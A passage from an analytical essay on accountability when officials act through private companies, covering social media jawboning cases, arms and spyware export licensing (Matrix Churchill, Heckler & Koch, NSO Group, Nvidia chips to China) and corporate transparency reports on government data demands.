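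Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reported that the parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026 and that Doughty approved it two days later, ending the case. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening five platforms with punishment unless they suppress protected speech, and from directing or vetoing their moderation decisions. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Its ban does not name the White House or the FBI, though the Fifth Circuit had thought both probably used coercion. The agencies can still send platforms information and call posts false. If the agencies break the terms, the court can only order them to retract what they said.

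The decree states that it is not an admission of anything, but officials described it as more than that. The Justice Department (2026) quoted Attorney General Pam Bondi as saying that the Biden administration had "coerced social media companies", and cited Doughty's earlier findings without mentioning that the Supreme Court had reversed the order based on them. Missouri's attorney general claimed the decree acknowledged that the Biden administration had censored posts about three topics. DiResta (2026) points out in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that the text merely repeats the plaintiffs' allegations, and that two of the three topics date from before Biden took office.

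DiResta, who researches online influence, argues that the government "wanted to lose" and that the decree leaves the agencies free to do what they had actually done. The first point is persuasive, because a settlement between parties who agree is weak evidence about what happened. The second goes a little too far, since the Supreme Court did not decide whether the officials had made threats. Nobody had to defend the 2021 emails at trial, and the administration that settled the case could blame its predecessor without consequences for itself.

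### A concrete threat in *NRA v. Vullo*

Four weeks before *Murthy*, the same justices had unanimously let a similar claim go ahead. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, had sued Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York. Her department was investigating insurance policies that the NRA offered its members, at least one of which unlawfully covered intentional crimes. The NRA alleged that Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed.

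In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticise a group forcefully but may not use their office to punish its speech through a third party. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The principle comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and had the police follow up. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors that courts use as guides: the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

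| | *Murthy* | *Vullo* |
|---|---|---|
| The officials' power | The White House could seek new laws or antitrust action | Vullo could investigate and fine the insurers directly |
| What they said | "Considering our options", and public remarks about reform | Allegedly, leniency in return for dropping gun groups |
| The company's own motives | Platforms already had rules against such posts | Nothing suggested that Lloyd's would have dropped all gun groups anyway |
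| What the plaintiffs wanted | An order against future pressure | Damages for past harm |
| Proof required | Evidence, after a long search for documents | Plausible allegations, which the Court assumed were true |

The last two differences matter as much as the nature of the threat. The NRA did not have to predict what Vullo would do next, and it had not yet had to prove that the meeting took place as it described. Its claim against her still failed because the appeals court in New York ruled in July 2025 that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law was already clear, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal on 23 February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, 2026). A plaintiff may therefore be unable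 to recover damages from an official even after identifying an unusually specific threat and winning a unanimous Supreme Court ruling that the threat was unlawful as alleged.

### Apple and ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let users report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents and alerted other users within five miles. Apple's lawyers vetted it for five weeks before approving it in April 2025, according to the developer's lawsuit as described in Axios' *ICEBlock creator sues Trump officials over Apple ban* (2025).

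Apple removed the app on 2 October 2025. That day, Bondi announced that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that "Apple did so", according to the *Amended Complaint* (2026) filed by the app's developer, Joshua Aaron. Apple's email to Aaron instead cited new information "provided to Apple by law enforcement" that showed the app broke Apple's rules, Fortune (2025) reported.

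The timing favours Bondi's account. Apple approved the app after five weeks of legal review, then removed it on the day of the demand. If Apple's account is right, the new information was important enough to overturn that review in a few hours. It may have been, since officials argued that the app endangered agents' lives, but Apple has not published the information and did not respond to NPR's request for comment (Michigan Public, 2025).

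Bondi took credit for the app's removal and had no reason to shift the blame, because many of her supporters wanted it gone. By taking credit, she gave Aaron the kind of evidence that the *Murthy* plaintiffs had struggled to find. Aaron sued her and other officials, but not Apple, in December 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* listed the case as ongoing in mid-2026.

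In a similar case, officials had pressed Facebook to remove a group that tracked ICE in Chicago, and Apple to remove an app called Eyes Up. On 17 April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso wrote that the officials' public statements were perhaps not direct threats to prosecute the companies, but were "intimations of a threat" (Miami Herald). The U.S. District Court's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* then forbade officials to pressure Facebook into suppressing the group, even informally. To grant the injunction, Alonso had to find the link between official and platform that was missing in *Murthy*.

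He could not order the companies to restore anything, though, because they are free to decide what they carry. In *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman concludes that the government had already won by keeping both tools offline for months. If the companies leave the tools offline, it will be harder to say that the government is still responsible, because a court order will be protecting the companies from its pressure.

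### ABC and Jimmy Kimmel

The suspension of Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show is harder to judge because neither side has said that officials caused it. In September 2025 Kimmel made remarks on ABC about the political response to the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television stations, including those that ABC's owner, Disney, runs itself. On 17 September he criticised the remarks on a podcast and said that companies could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended the show within hours and brought it back six days later.

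Disney said it had acted "to avoid further inflaming a tense situation" and that some of the comments were ill-timed, but it did not mention Carr. Carr denies making threats, according to Feedbagel's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act would allow lawsuits over alleged government coercion*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually supports the administration, compared Carr's comment to a mafioso's threat against a bar and called it "dangerous as hell", according to *The JAWBONE Act*, an article from the conservative think tank AEI.

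Carr's words look coercive under the courts' four factors, since he had power over the stations and mentioned consequences. But Disney also had commercial reasons to act. Before ABC suspended the programme, Nexstar, which owns many local ABC stations, announced that it would stop airing the show. Nexstar said this was its own decision, but it was seeking the FCC's approval for a large merger and would have had little reason to admit any fear of losing it. Disney's quick reversal suggests it had not made a settled judgement about Kimmel's remarks, though viewers and performers were also protesting against the suspension. Anyone who sued Carr would face the argument that the company had its own reasons to act, which defeated the *Murthy* plaintiffs.

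### Making officials disclose their contacts

Cruz and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) describes it as a response to both the Biden administration's pressure over COVID-19 and the Trump administration's pressure on broadcasters. The bill would let people sue an agency or its employees for jawboning and claim damages, even if the company had refused to remove anything, according to *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, from Wyden's office. Agencies would also have to send Congress certain communications with companies.

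Accounts differ on who would see those communications. Wyden's office mentions Congress, while Feiner (2026), in *The bill that would let Jimmy Kimmel sue Brendan Carr is here*, describes public disclosure. If only a congressional committee reads them, a user whose post has disappeared will not learn from them that an official had reported it. But a committee can question the official, which is closer to accountability as Bovens defines it than publication alone.

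A log of when officials contacted platforms would help with one of the problems in *Murthy*, where claims failed because nobody could establish what had happened first. But users would also need to know when the platform acted and which rule it applied, which only the platform can tell them. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta require officials to state which rule a post breaks and what evidence they have, and that it publish data on these requests. Companies' reports on government takedowns had often left out requests that cited the platform's rules rather than the law.

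One objection to such laws is that they could discourage useful contact. After the *Murthy* ruling, Nora Benavidez of the media campaign group Free Press argued that the government should sometimes be encouraged to give platforms facts, for example about foreign interference in elections. A duty to disclose does not forbid this, and the bill's right to sue targets coercion. But courts admit that the line between persuading and coercing is not always clear, and a cautious agency lawyer might advise staff not to contact platforms at all. The risk is greater because people could sue over a request that the platform ignored.

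Publishing every contact could cause harm too. If the FBI warns a platform about a foreign influence campaign, the people running the campaign would learn from an immediate public record that investigators had noticed it. A log that names individual posts could also draw attention to users whom an official had wrongly reported. Delaying publication and removing names would reduce both problems, and neither problem justifies hiding how many requests an agency makes or how often platforms agree to them.

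Officials could also avoid a log by using the phone. A law that covered only written messages would have missed Slavitt's angriest calls with Facebook. The notes of those calls came from a congressional committee's investigation. Carr made his remark on a podcast, so it was public without a log. The bill may also not cover members of Congress. AEI describes the bill's target as government agencies and employees. The Congressional Research Service notes that lawmakers also write to companies urging them to act, and that a court has held at least one lawmaker immune from this kind of suit.

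Supporters of the bill include the civil liberties group FIRE and the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* argues that informal pressure can escape meaningful review by judges. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

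## Arms, spyware and chip export licences

An arms sale normally leaves paperwork because the seller needs an export licence, whereas officials who press a social media platform by phone may leave no record of what they asked for. But officials grant the licence based on what the seller and buyer tell them, so it does not settle who is responsible.

### What a licence covers

An exporter first works out whether its product is on a government's control list. If it is, the exporter applies for a licence and describes the goods, the buyer and the final user. For weapons, it normally attaches an end-user certificate, in which the buyer's government states where the goods will stay and promises not to pass them on without permission. Officials check the application against their country's policy. In Britain and the European Union, they are supposed to refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer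 will use the goods to seriously violate the laws of war. Unlike the exporter, they can ask embassies and intelligence agencies about the buyer.

Licensing officials mostly work from documents and seldom inspect goods after delivery. The seller often knows more about the customer, because its staff negotiate the contract, train the users and supply the spare parts. Export law therefore makes the seller responsible for classifying its product correctly, describing the deal truthfully and stopping if something looks wrong. Under US rules a company cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts, because "knowledge" of a violation includes being aware that one is highly probable.

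A company can still be responsible for compliance after the government approves a sale. The licence shows that officials accepted the deal as described, but the seller is responsible for the accuracy of that description. A licence is a good defence if the seller told the truth but a poor one if it lied, unless officials knew the truth anyway. British prosecutors encountered that exception in 1992.

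### Matrix Churchill

Matrix Churchill, a machine tool maker in Coventry, sold lathes to Iraq in the late 1980s. The same lathe can shape car parts or artillery shells. According to SourceWatch's *Scott Report*, prosecutors charged three executives in 1991 with deceiving the government about the lathes' intended use in their export licence applications. The executives replied that the government knew exactly what they were selling, partly because the managing director, Paul Henderson, had regularly passed information about Iraq to British intelligence.

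Government files supported them. Oxford University Press' *The Scott Report* recounts that several ministers signed public interest immunity certificates, which ask a judge to keep documents out of a trial, but the judge ordered the release of most of the papers. The trial opened in October 1992 and collapsed the next month, after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, admitted in court that he had been "economical with the actualité" in earlier evidence and had known that the machines could make shells.

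The government then asked a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* (Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier, 1996) lists the main findings of his report of February 1996, which was about 2,000 pages long. Scott found that ministers had approved the export of lathes knowing that Iraq would use them to make shells. Intelligence reports of November 1987 had given firm evidence that the tools in one set of licences were for munitions, but two trade department officials left this out of their witness statements for the prosecution. Deletions from one of those statements had made a fair passage misleading.

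The executives' defence also drew on a meeting in January 1988, when Clark talked to machine tool makers about their exports. Two of the country's most senior civil servants found the record of Clark's remarks ambiguous. Scott concluded that it would be hard to criticise manufacturers who claimed to have understood them the same way. Customs, which ran the prosecution, had asked what Clark said but had not considered how his audience would have understood it.

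In the debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 15 February 1996 vol 271 cc1139-64* (1996), however, the trade secretary, Ian Lang, said that the junior ministers who approved the licences at issue in the trial had not seen the intelligence reports, and that Scott did not blame them for this. That may be compatible with Scott's finding about the shells, because Matrix Churchill had several licences and ministers could have known about some while officials failed to warn them about others. But Robin Cook, for the opposition, quoted Scott as finding the intelligence so strong that treating the tools as possibly civilian amounted to the "use of a blind eye".

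Ministers also shifted responsibility for the immunity certificates, saying that the law obliged them to sign and that the judge would decide what to release anyway. Scott thought this claimed duty had no sound legal foundation, while the government insisted that it had followed established case law. One certificate would have stopped Henderson from testifying about his help to the intelligence agencies, unless the judge ruled otherwise. Michael Heseltine, then in charge of the trade department, thought that withholding the documents would be unjust and signed only after lawyers had redrafted his certificate. His case shows that a minister could object, but the prosecution never told the judge about his reservations.

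Scott cleared the ministers of trying to send innocent men to prison, and Lang emphasised this. Scott also found that ministers had secretly relaxed the guidelines on sales to Iraq and then given Parliament inaccurate answers about it. He called every decision to withhold information from Parliament "an avoidance, and sometimes an evasion, pro tanto, of ministerial accountability". Cook complained that Lang blamed the opposition, officials and the system but "accepted no blame for Ministers". The government won the Commons division on the report by one vote, and no minister resigned.

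Defendants may have a complete defence if the government knew what they were doing, but the government holds the evidence for it. The Matrix Churchill executives escaped conviction because a judge made the government disclose its files. In the related Ordtech case, a court convicted three businessmen of supplying arms to Iraq through Jordan after the prosecution failed to disclose documents that would have helped them. The Court of Appeal later concluded that they had not had a fair trial.

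### Heckler & Koch

Heckler & Koch, Germany's biggest gunmaker, sold assault rifles and submachine guns to Mexico's defence ministry, which resold them to police forces around the country. The German Foreign Office feared human rights abuses in the Mexican states of Chiapas, Chihuahua, Guerrero and Jalisco. Officials were willing to license sales for the rest of Mexico, so they asked for end-use declarations naming the states that would receive the guns.

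The scheme failed. According to a leaked customs report cited in Tufts University's *Heckler & Koch's G-36 Rifles in Mexico*, 4,767 of the 9,472 rifles sold to Mexico between 2003 and 2011 went to the four states. Some were linked to the killing and disappearance of students at Iguala, in Guerrero, in 2014. A company whistleblower had already alerted the peace activist Jürgen Grässlin, whose lawyer filed a criminal complaint in 2010.

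Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) gave the final ruling on the convictions in March 2021. According to BGH (2021), Mexican officials filled in the declarations to suit the licence, leaving out the four states at the suggestion of people working for Heckler & Koch. In January 2007, a Heckler & Koch team leader and the company's sales agent planned to tell the Mexicans which states to name. Twelve deliveries worth €3.73 million went to states that the declarations had deliberately left out.

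The regional court in Stuttgart had convicted two former employees in February 2019. The head of sales received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. A clerk, who had followed instructions and made no important decisions, received a suspended sentence of one year and five months. The court acquitted three former managers, including an ex-chief executive, because it could not prove that they knew of the deception. Much of the argument was about a sticky note in the clerk's handwriting, which read "Guerrero has to be taken out". Prosecutors said the chief executive had dictated it, but the judge was not convinced.

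Officials had required the declarations and trusted them, but the licences named only "Mexico" or "various police units in Mexico" as the destination. The Federal Court therefore accepted that the list of states in the declarations was a condition for getting a licence but not part of the licence itself. This meant that a rifle sent to Guerrero was a licensed export, even though no official would have approved sending it there.

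German law required two licences for each sale, one under a war weapons statute and one under a foreign trade statute. Under the war weapons statute, a licence obtained by deception stays valid until officials withdraw it, but the foreign trade statute treats it as no licence at all. The employees were therefore guilty only under the foreign trade statute. The court said that closing this gap was parliament's job.

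One shipment of 370 rifles shows how splitting a decision between two offices could leave nobody responsible. The economics ministry approved the shipment based on an arbitrary declaration. The export office, without seeing the declaration, then issued its own licence because the ministry had already issued one. The employees had deceived the ministry, but the war weapons law did not punish that. They had not deceived the export office, because it had not asked. The courts acquitted both employees over this shipment.

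At the trial, Heckler & Koch and the ministry each accused the other of devising the misleading wording of the declaration. In *Heckler & Koch fined over illegal arms for Mexico* (Knight, 2019), the former MP Jan van Aken, who observed most of the hearings, says the firm claimed that the ministry had suggested the wording, which the ministry denied. He guessed that officials had listed what the declaration could not include and asked for a new one. If so, they showed the company how to get approval without directly telling it to lie. *Case 02* (GN-STAT, 2020), a set of campaigners' notes on the trial, summarises the defence as blaming the authorities, the Mexicans or a dead man, apparently a sales executive who died in 2015.

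The officials had reasons not to look closely. One from the economics ministry testified that the ministry saw its role as supporting German firms, and that exports helped keep a supplier of the German army in business. The same official said of weapons after delivery, "Gone is gone." According to DW's *Heckler & Koch's illegal arms deal with Mexico* (2019), the chief prosecutor said it had been clear from the beginning where the guns would go. Yet no official faced charges. Campaigners extended their complaint to the licensing officials in 2012, according to *Trial Monitoring*, but prosecutors shelved it.

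Judge Frank Maurer said that whether to permit an arms export is "exclusively a political decision, not a legal one". That fairly describes a criminal court's job, but it leaves the officials' conduct to politicians, who had no equivalent of the Scott inquiry. In *Heckler-und-Koch-Urteil*, the local journalist Himmelheber (2020) describes applying for the written judgment while the company's lawyer argued that his publication was not a proper newspaper. The court agreed to release a redacted copy 17 months after the verdict.

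| | Matrix Churchill | Heckler & Koch |
|---|---|---|
| What the officials knew | Some ministers and officials knew that Iraq would make shells | They doubted four states' police and trusted declarations about them |
| Who stood trial | Three executives | Five former employees |
| Result | The case collapsed | Two suspended sentences and three acquittals |
| What happened to officials | Scott criticised them by name, and no minister resigned | Prosecutors did not investigate them |

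The courts confiscated the company's revenue from the illegal sales, with no deduction for the cost of making the guns. The Federal Court upheld about €3 million of this in 2021 and set the rest aside for a separate ruling. NRWZ, Himmelheber's local news site, later reported that Heckler & Koch had to hand over the full €3.7 million. The company objected that none of its directors had committed an offence, but the court answered that a company must give up such money even if its directors acted in good faith.

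Campaigners judged the state more harshly. In ECCHR's *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021), Grässlin's lawyer, Holger Rothbauer, says the government had always presented end-use declarations as part of the licence, and calls them a "fig leaf". Officials did try to keep the guns out of four states, but instead of writing the restriction into the licence, they relied on the word of a buyer whose police they did not trust.

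### What arms companies say about their own checks

In 2018, Amnesty International wrote to 22 arms companies to ask how they checked whether customers would use their products to abuse people. Amnesty's *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019) reports that eight replied, including BAE Systems, Raytheon and Rolls-Royce, and 14 did not, including Boeing and Heckler & Koch. No company answered all the questions, and none gave an example of withdrawing a product because of how a customer had used it.

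Most of the arms companies that replied to Amnesty International said that assessing human rights risks was the job of the governments that license their exports. Rolls-Royce said that deciding which markets were acceptable was the job of governments, "not of individual companies". Amnesty's *Arms companies failing to address human rights risks* (2019) quotes other replies. BAE Systems called Amnesty's conclusions "false and misleading" and said it had its own policy on what it sells, but when asked about Saudi Arabia, it said its work there was "subject to UK government approval and oversight". Amnesty had traced a bomb fragment from a 2017 air strike in Yemen that killed six children and their parents to a Raytheon factory in Arizona. Raytheon said it did not discuss products or customers, and that the State Department, the Defense Department and Congress reviewed its exports.

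Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, and it acknowledged that it could not measure how well the companies' policies worked in practice. The companies' silence is also weak evidence, since a company might check its customers carefully but prefer not to tell Amnesty. The comparison between companies and states is more persuasive. By 2019 eight European governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had stopped or sharply restricted arms licences for the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. Amnesty knew of no company that had chosen to stop supplying the coalition while its government still allowed the sales.

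The companies have a case, since a manufacturer lacks a government's access to intelligence, and it would be odd for BAE's board to run British policy towards Saudi Arabia. They also say they cannot control a weapon once a foreign air force owns it. Amnesty replies that companies can study a customer's record before selling, put conditions in the contract and stop servicing the aircraft if the customer breaks them. It adds that many already do similar checks for bribery. This is a good answer because arms contracts often include years of maintenance, which gives the seller influence long after the government has issued the export licence.

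Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, on which Amnesty relied, a company's duty to respect human rights does not depend on what its own government requires. In a 2022 information note, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, the expert body that promotes the principles, said that a licence does not replace an arms company's own checks. *Human rights due diligence within the arms industry* (2025) quotes the Working Group's complaint that "limited attention" had gone to the duties and liability of arms exporters compared with other industries. A joint statement by 40 organisations, published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023), cites the Working Group as saying that no arms company is known to carry out proper human rights checks. However, the principles are not binding law, and a company that ignores them may suffer only damage to its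 reputation.

### NSO Group's claim to immunity

The Israeli company NSO Group pointed to its government customers' authority and also claimed a share of their legal protection. It sells governments Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone, and needs the Israeli defence ministry's permission to export it. In October 2019 WhatsApp and its owner, Facebook, sued NSO in California for using a flaw in WhatsApp to attack about 1,400 devices.

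Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. NSO argued that it should be immune too, because it had acted as an agent for foreign states that used Pegasus against criminals and terrorists. The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, rejected this argument in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling in November 2021. The appeals court held that a 1976 law determines which entities can claim a state's immunity. A company qualifies if it is an organ of a foreign state or if a foreign state owns most of its shares. NSO met neither test, and its government customers' use of its software did not change that. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023.

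A different rule would have let a state extend its immunity to any contractor it hired. NSO's government customers were already beyond WhatsApp's reach, so if NSO had also been immune, nobody would have had to answer for the attacks in an American court. AT&T's customers were in a similar position after they lost first the company and then the government as defendants.

The lawsuit then tested NSO's other defence, that its customers alone operate Pegasus. In court papers made public in 2024, WhatsApp's lawyers argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and that NSO's system did the rest. NSO maintained that its clients ran the system, but the papers also showed that it had cut off ten customers for abusing Pegasus, which is hard to reconcile with having no control. In December 2024 Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of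 service. She also penalised it for failing to hand over its source code properly.

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 for its costs and $167 million in punitive damages against NSO. That October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, because she considered the larger sum legally excessive. She also issued a permanent injunction forbidding NSO to target WhatsApp, and NSO appealed. The injunction was probably a heavier penalty than the damages, because NSO sells access to phones and had warned that such an order could put it out of business.

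Israeli export licences did not protect NSO from the US government. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist, saying it had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and others.

### Nvidia's chips and China

The US has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, which dominates the market, responded by designing weaker chips that fell below the limits. In April 2025 the government told it that one of these, the H20, also needed a licence. By August officials had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government.

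In January 2026 the Commerce Department set the conditions, which included independent laboratory testing and a cap tied to US sales. Nvidia told investors the following month that officials had approved small amounts for Chinese customers but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them. China's government was discouraging purchases.

The payments weaken the licence as a safeguard. A licensing office is supposed to be able to refuse a sale, but an office whose government takes a quarter of the price has a reason to approve it. The German official who thought exports should keep Heckler & Koch in business had a similar conflict of interest, but Germany did not take a share of each sale.

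Smuggling raises a separate problem, because much of it passes through countries where no licence is needed. Under rules from 2023, a company in Singapore could generally buy the chips freely unless its parent was in China or another restricted country. The government made no decision about such a buyer, so the seller's own checks mattered more. Senators have focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese firms get around the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

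Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a different answer on smuggling in general when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

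| Question | Nvidia | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Are chips reaching China illegally? | Huang, May 2025: there was no evidence of diversion. Huang, December 2026: yes | Kessler, the head of export controls, June 2025: yes. Justice Department, December 2025: it had broken up a network accused of smuggling chips worth $160 million |
| Did Nvidia break the rules? | Huang, December 2026: it complied | A Justice Department official, December 2026: there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia |
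| Who vouches for buyers in China? | Nvidia, December 2025: customers are "vetted by the Department of Commerce" | Commerce, January 2026: buyers must show that they have adequate security procedures |

On the last question, Nvidia cites the department's vetting, while the department relies partly on what Nvidia and the buyer submit, much as the German ministry depended on Mexican declarations. The Justice Department official's statement helps Nvidia, but it is about evidence of wrongdoing, not whether Nvidia asked enough questions about buyers such as Megaspeed.

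The hearing also covered Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. He had resigned in November over reports about his conduct and returned within two weeks. NPR reported that Nvidia's board cited input from the US government when it said his return posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the senators Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. If officials did advise the board, the government helped vouch for the head of a company whose exports it regulates.

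The senators sought to hold Nvidia accountable despite the government's approval, and to hold the government accountable too. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promises to find out "who knew what and when they knew it". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit before national security and asked "why our government let him do that". The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

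It remains hard to establish what Huang knew. House investigators questioned him privately for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. The count alone proves little, because a chief executive may not know the details of individual orders. Nvidia's records of its checks on Megaspeed, and any warnings Commerce sent the company, would be better evidence.

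### Whether published licensing data changed decisions

Scott's report helped bring about regular publication of British licensing decisions. The Labour government elected in 1997 began issuing annual reports in 1999, and the EU started to compile its members' figures at about the same time. The reports list the value and type of goods licensed for each country, and how many applications governments refused. The Small Arms Survey, a Geneva research group, has published the Small Arms Trade Transparency Barometer since 2004, scoring major exporters out of 25 on how promptly, clearly and fully they report that trade.

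It is hard to find a licence that any government refused or revoked because of these publications. Germany was already issuing annual arms export reports when Heckler & Koch's rifles went to Mexico. Those reports gave figures for whole countries, so they could not show whether a rifle had gone to Guerrero or to a permitted state. The whistleblower exposed the scheme. The Barometer could not have exposed it either, because it grades governments on their reporting, and a government can score highly while arming an abusive police force.

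The British dispute over arms sales to Saudi Arabia is the best candidate for a case in which published licensing figures had an effect. The Campaign Against Arms Trade used official figures to show how much Britain had licensed since the war in Yemen began, and took the government to court. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes broke the laws of war. The government stopped granting new licences for arms that the Saudi-led coalition might use in Yemen. It resumed licensing in July 2020 after deciding that any violations were "isolated incidents", and the campaigners lost a second case in 2023. The 2019 ruling depended on how officials had made their decisions, which came out through the lawsuit rather than the published figures.

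The published export figures are incomplete. British "open" licences allow repeated shipments and have no monetary value recorded in the statistics, so the totals leave out some trade. Several EU countries have reported the licences they granted but not full figures for what their companies delivered. Publication may still make officials more careful in ways nobody can observe, because a licence they never grant causes no scandal.

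EU governments also share some licensing information privately. When one of them refuses an arms licence, it tells the others why. Any member that receives an essentially identical application within three years must consult the government that refused, and must explain its decision if it approves the sale. The public never sees these exchanges, but they come closer than the annual reports to accountability as Bovens defines it, because another government is entitled to ask for reasons before the weapons leave.

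## Transparency reports and what they achieved

Governments publish the figures on arms exports, but the figures on government demands to phone and internet companies mostly come from the companies. They issue periodic transparency reports on how many demands they received and how they responded. Google started the practice in 2010, writing, "We believe that greater transparency will lead to less censorship" (Google, 2010).

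### What a report contains

Google's first release covered the second half of 2009. It listed, by country, how many times government agencies had asked for users' data or for the removal of content. US authorities made 3,560 requests for data, according to *Google Tool Reveals Government Hunger For Data* (Claburn, 2010). Google also published how many removal requests it had turned down, but it could not yet do the same for data requests, and it did not describe the nature of the requests.

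Many companies have since added the legal form of each request, the number of accounts it named and the share of requests that produced some data. The legal form matters because a US search warrant needs a judge's approval and a subpoena usually doesn't. The share is harder to interpret. Companies commonly count a request as answered if they provided any data, so a company that gave the police a name but refused to hand over messages looks the same as one that gave them everything. A low share may mean that the company is strict or that the police sent many badly drafted requests.

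Few companies followed Google at first. Ballard and Parsons (2022), in *Mixed traditions*, cite a count of two technology companies publishing reports worldwide in 2012 and 71 in 2020. Much of the growth came after Edward Snowden's leaks of 2013, when companies wanted to show customers that they were not simply opening their servers to the NSA. The digital rights group Access Now, which has kept an index of the reports since 2014, found in 2019 that reporting had stagnated after the initial rush.

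Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* (2025) found that firms in Africa, Asia and Latin America, such as MTN and MercadoLibre, had started to report, as had some companies outside the technology sector, but Spotify, PayPal and Venmo had not. X published a new report in September 2024 but took down every report Twitter had issued before Elon Musk bought it, so readers could no longer compare the new and old figures on the company's site. The old reports had been voluntary, so no law stopped X from removing them.

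Global Network Initiative's *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (2026) calls reporting standard practice in the technology industry. That is true of the biggest companies, but newer ones have largely avoided it, according to Whittaker's *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (2026). Whittaker cites Oura, which makes fitness rings, holds health and location data on millions of people, and does not publish how often governments ask for that data.

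### What US companies may reveal about secret orders

American companies cannot report all government demands with the same precision. The FBI can send a national security letter without a judge's approval. The letter requires a company to hand over records about a customer, but not the content of messages. The government can also use orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which may cover content and mostly come from the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Both usually come with a gag order.

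Until 2014 the government treated even the total number of national security demands for a company's user data as classified. After Snowden's leaks, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to publish their totals. They dropped their cases in January 2014, when the Justice Department agreed to let them publish ranges instead of exact numbers. Congress wrote a version of this settlement into law in 2015, and companies can now choose between four reporting formats, which the Ninth Circuit listed in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023).

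| How often | What the company can show separately | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | National security letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, with some further detail | 0–999 |
| Twice a year | The same three categories, with less detail | 0–499 |
| Twice a year | Nothing, only a combined total | 0–249 |
| Once a year | Nothing, only a combined total | 0–99 |

Suppose one company received no secret demands in six months, a second received one and a third received 249. If all three choose the third format, they all print "0–249", so a reader cannot tell from this lowest band whether a company has ever received a secret demand. If the first company receives 249 demands in the next six months, its report will not change. If the third receives one more than before, it will print "250–499", which looks like a sharp rise.

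The U.S. Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019) sets similar bands for the number of "customer selectors" (identifiers such as email addresses) that the demands targeted. It also requires a company to wait 540 days before including the first FISA order on a new product.

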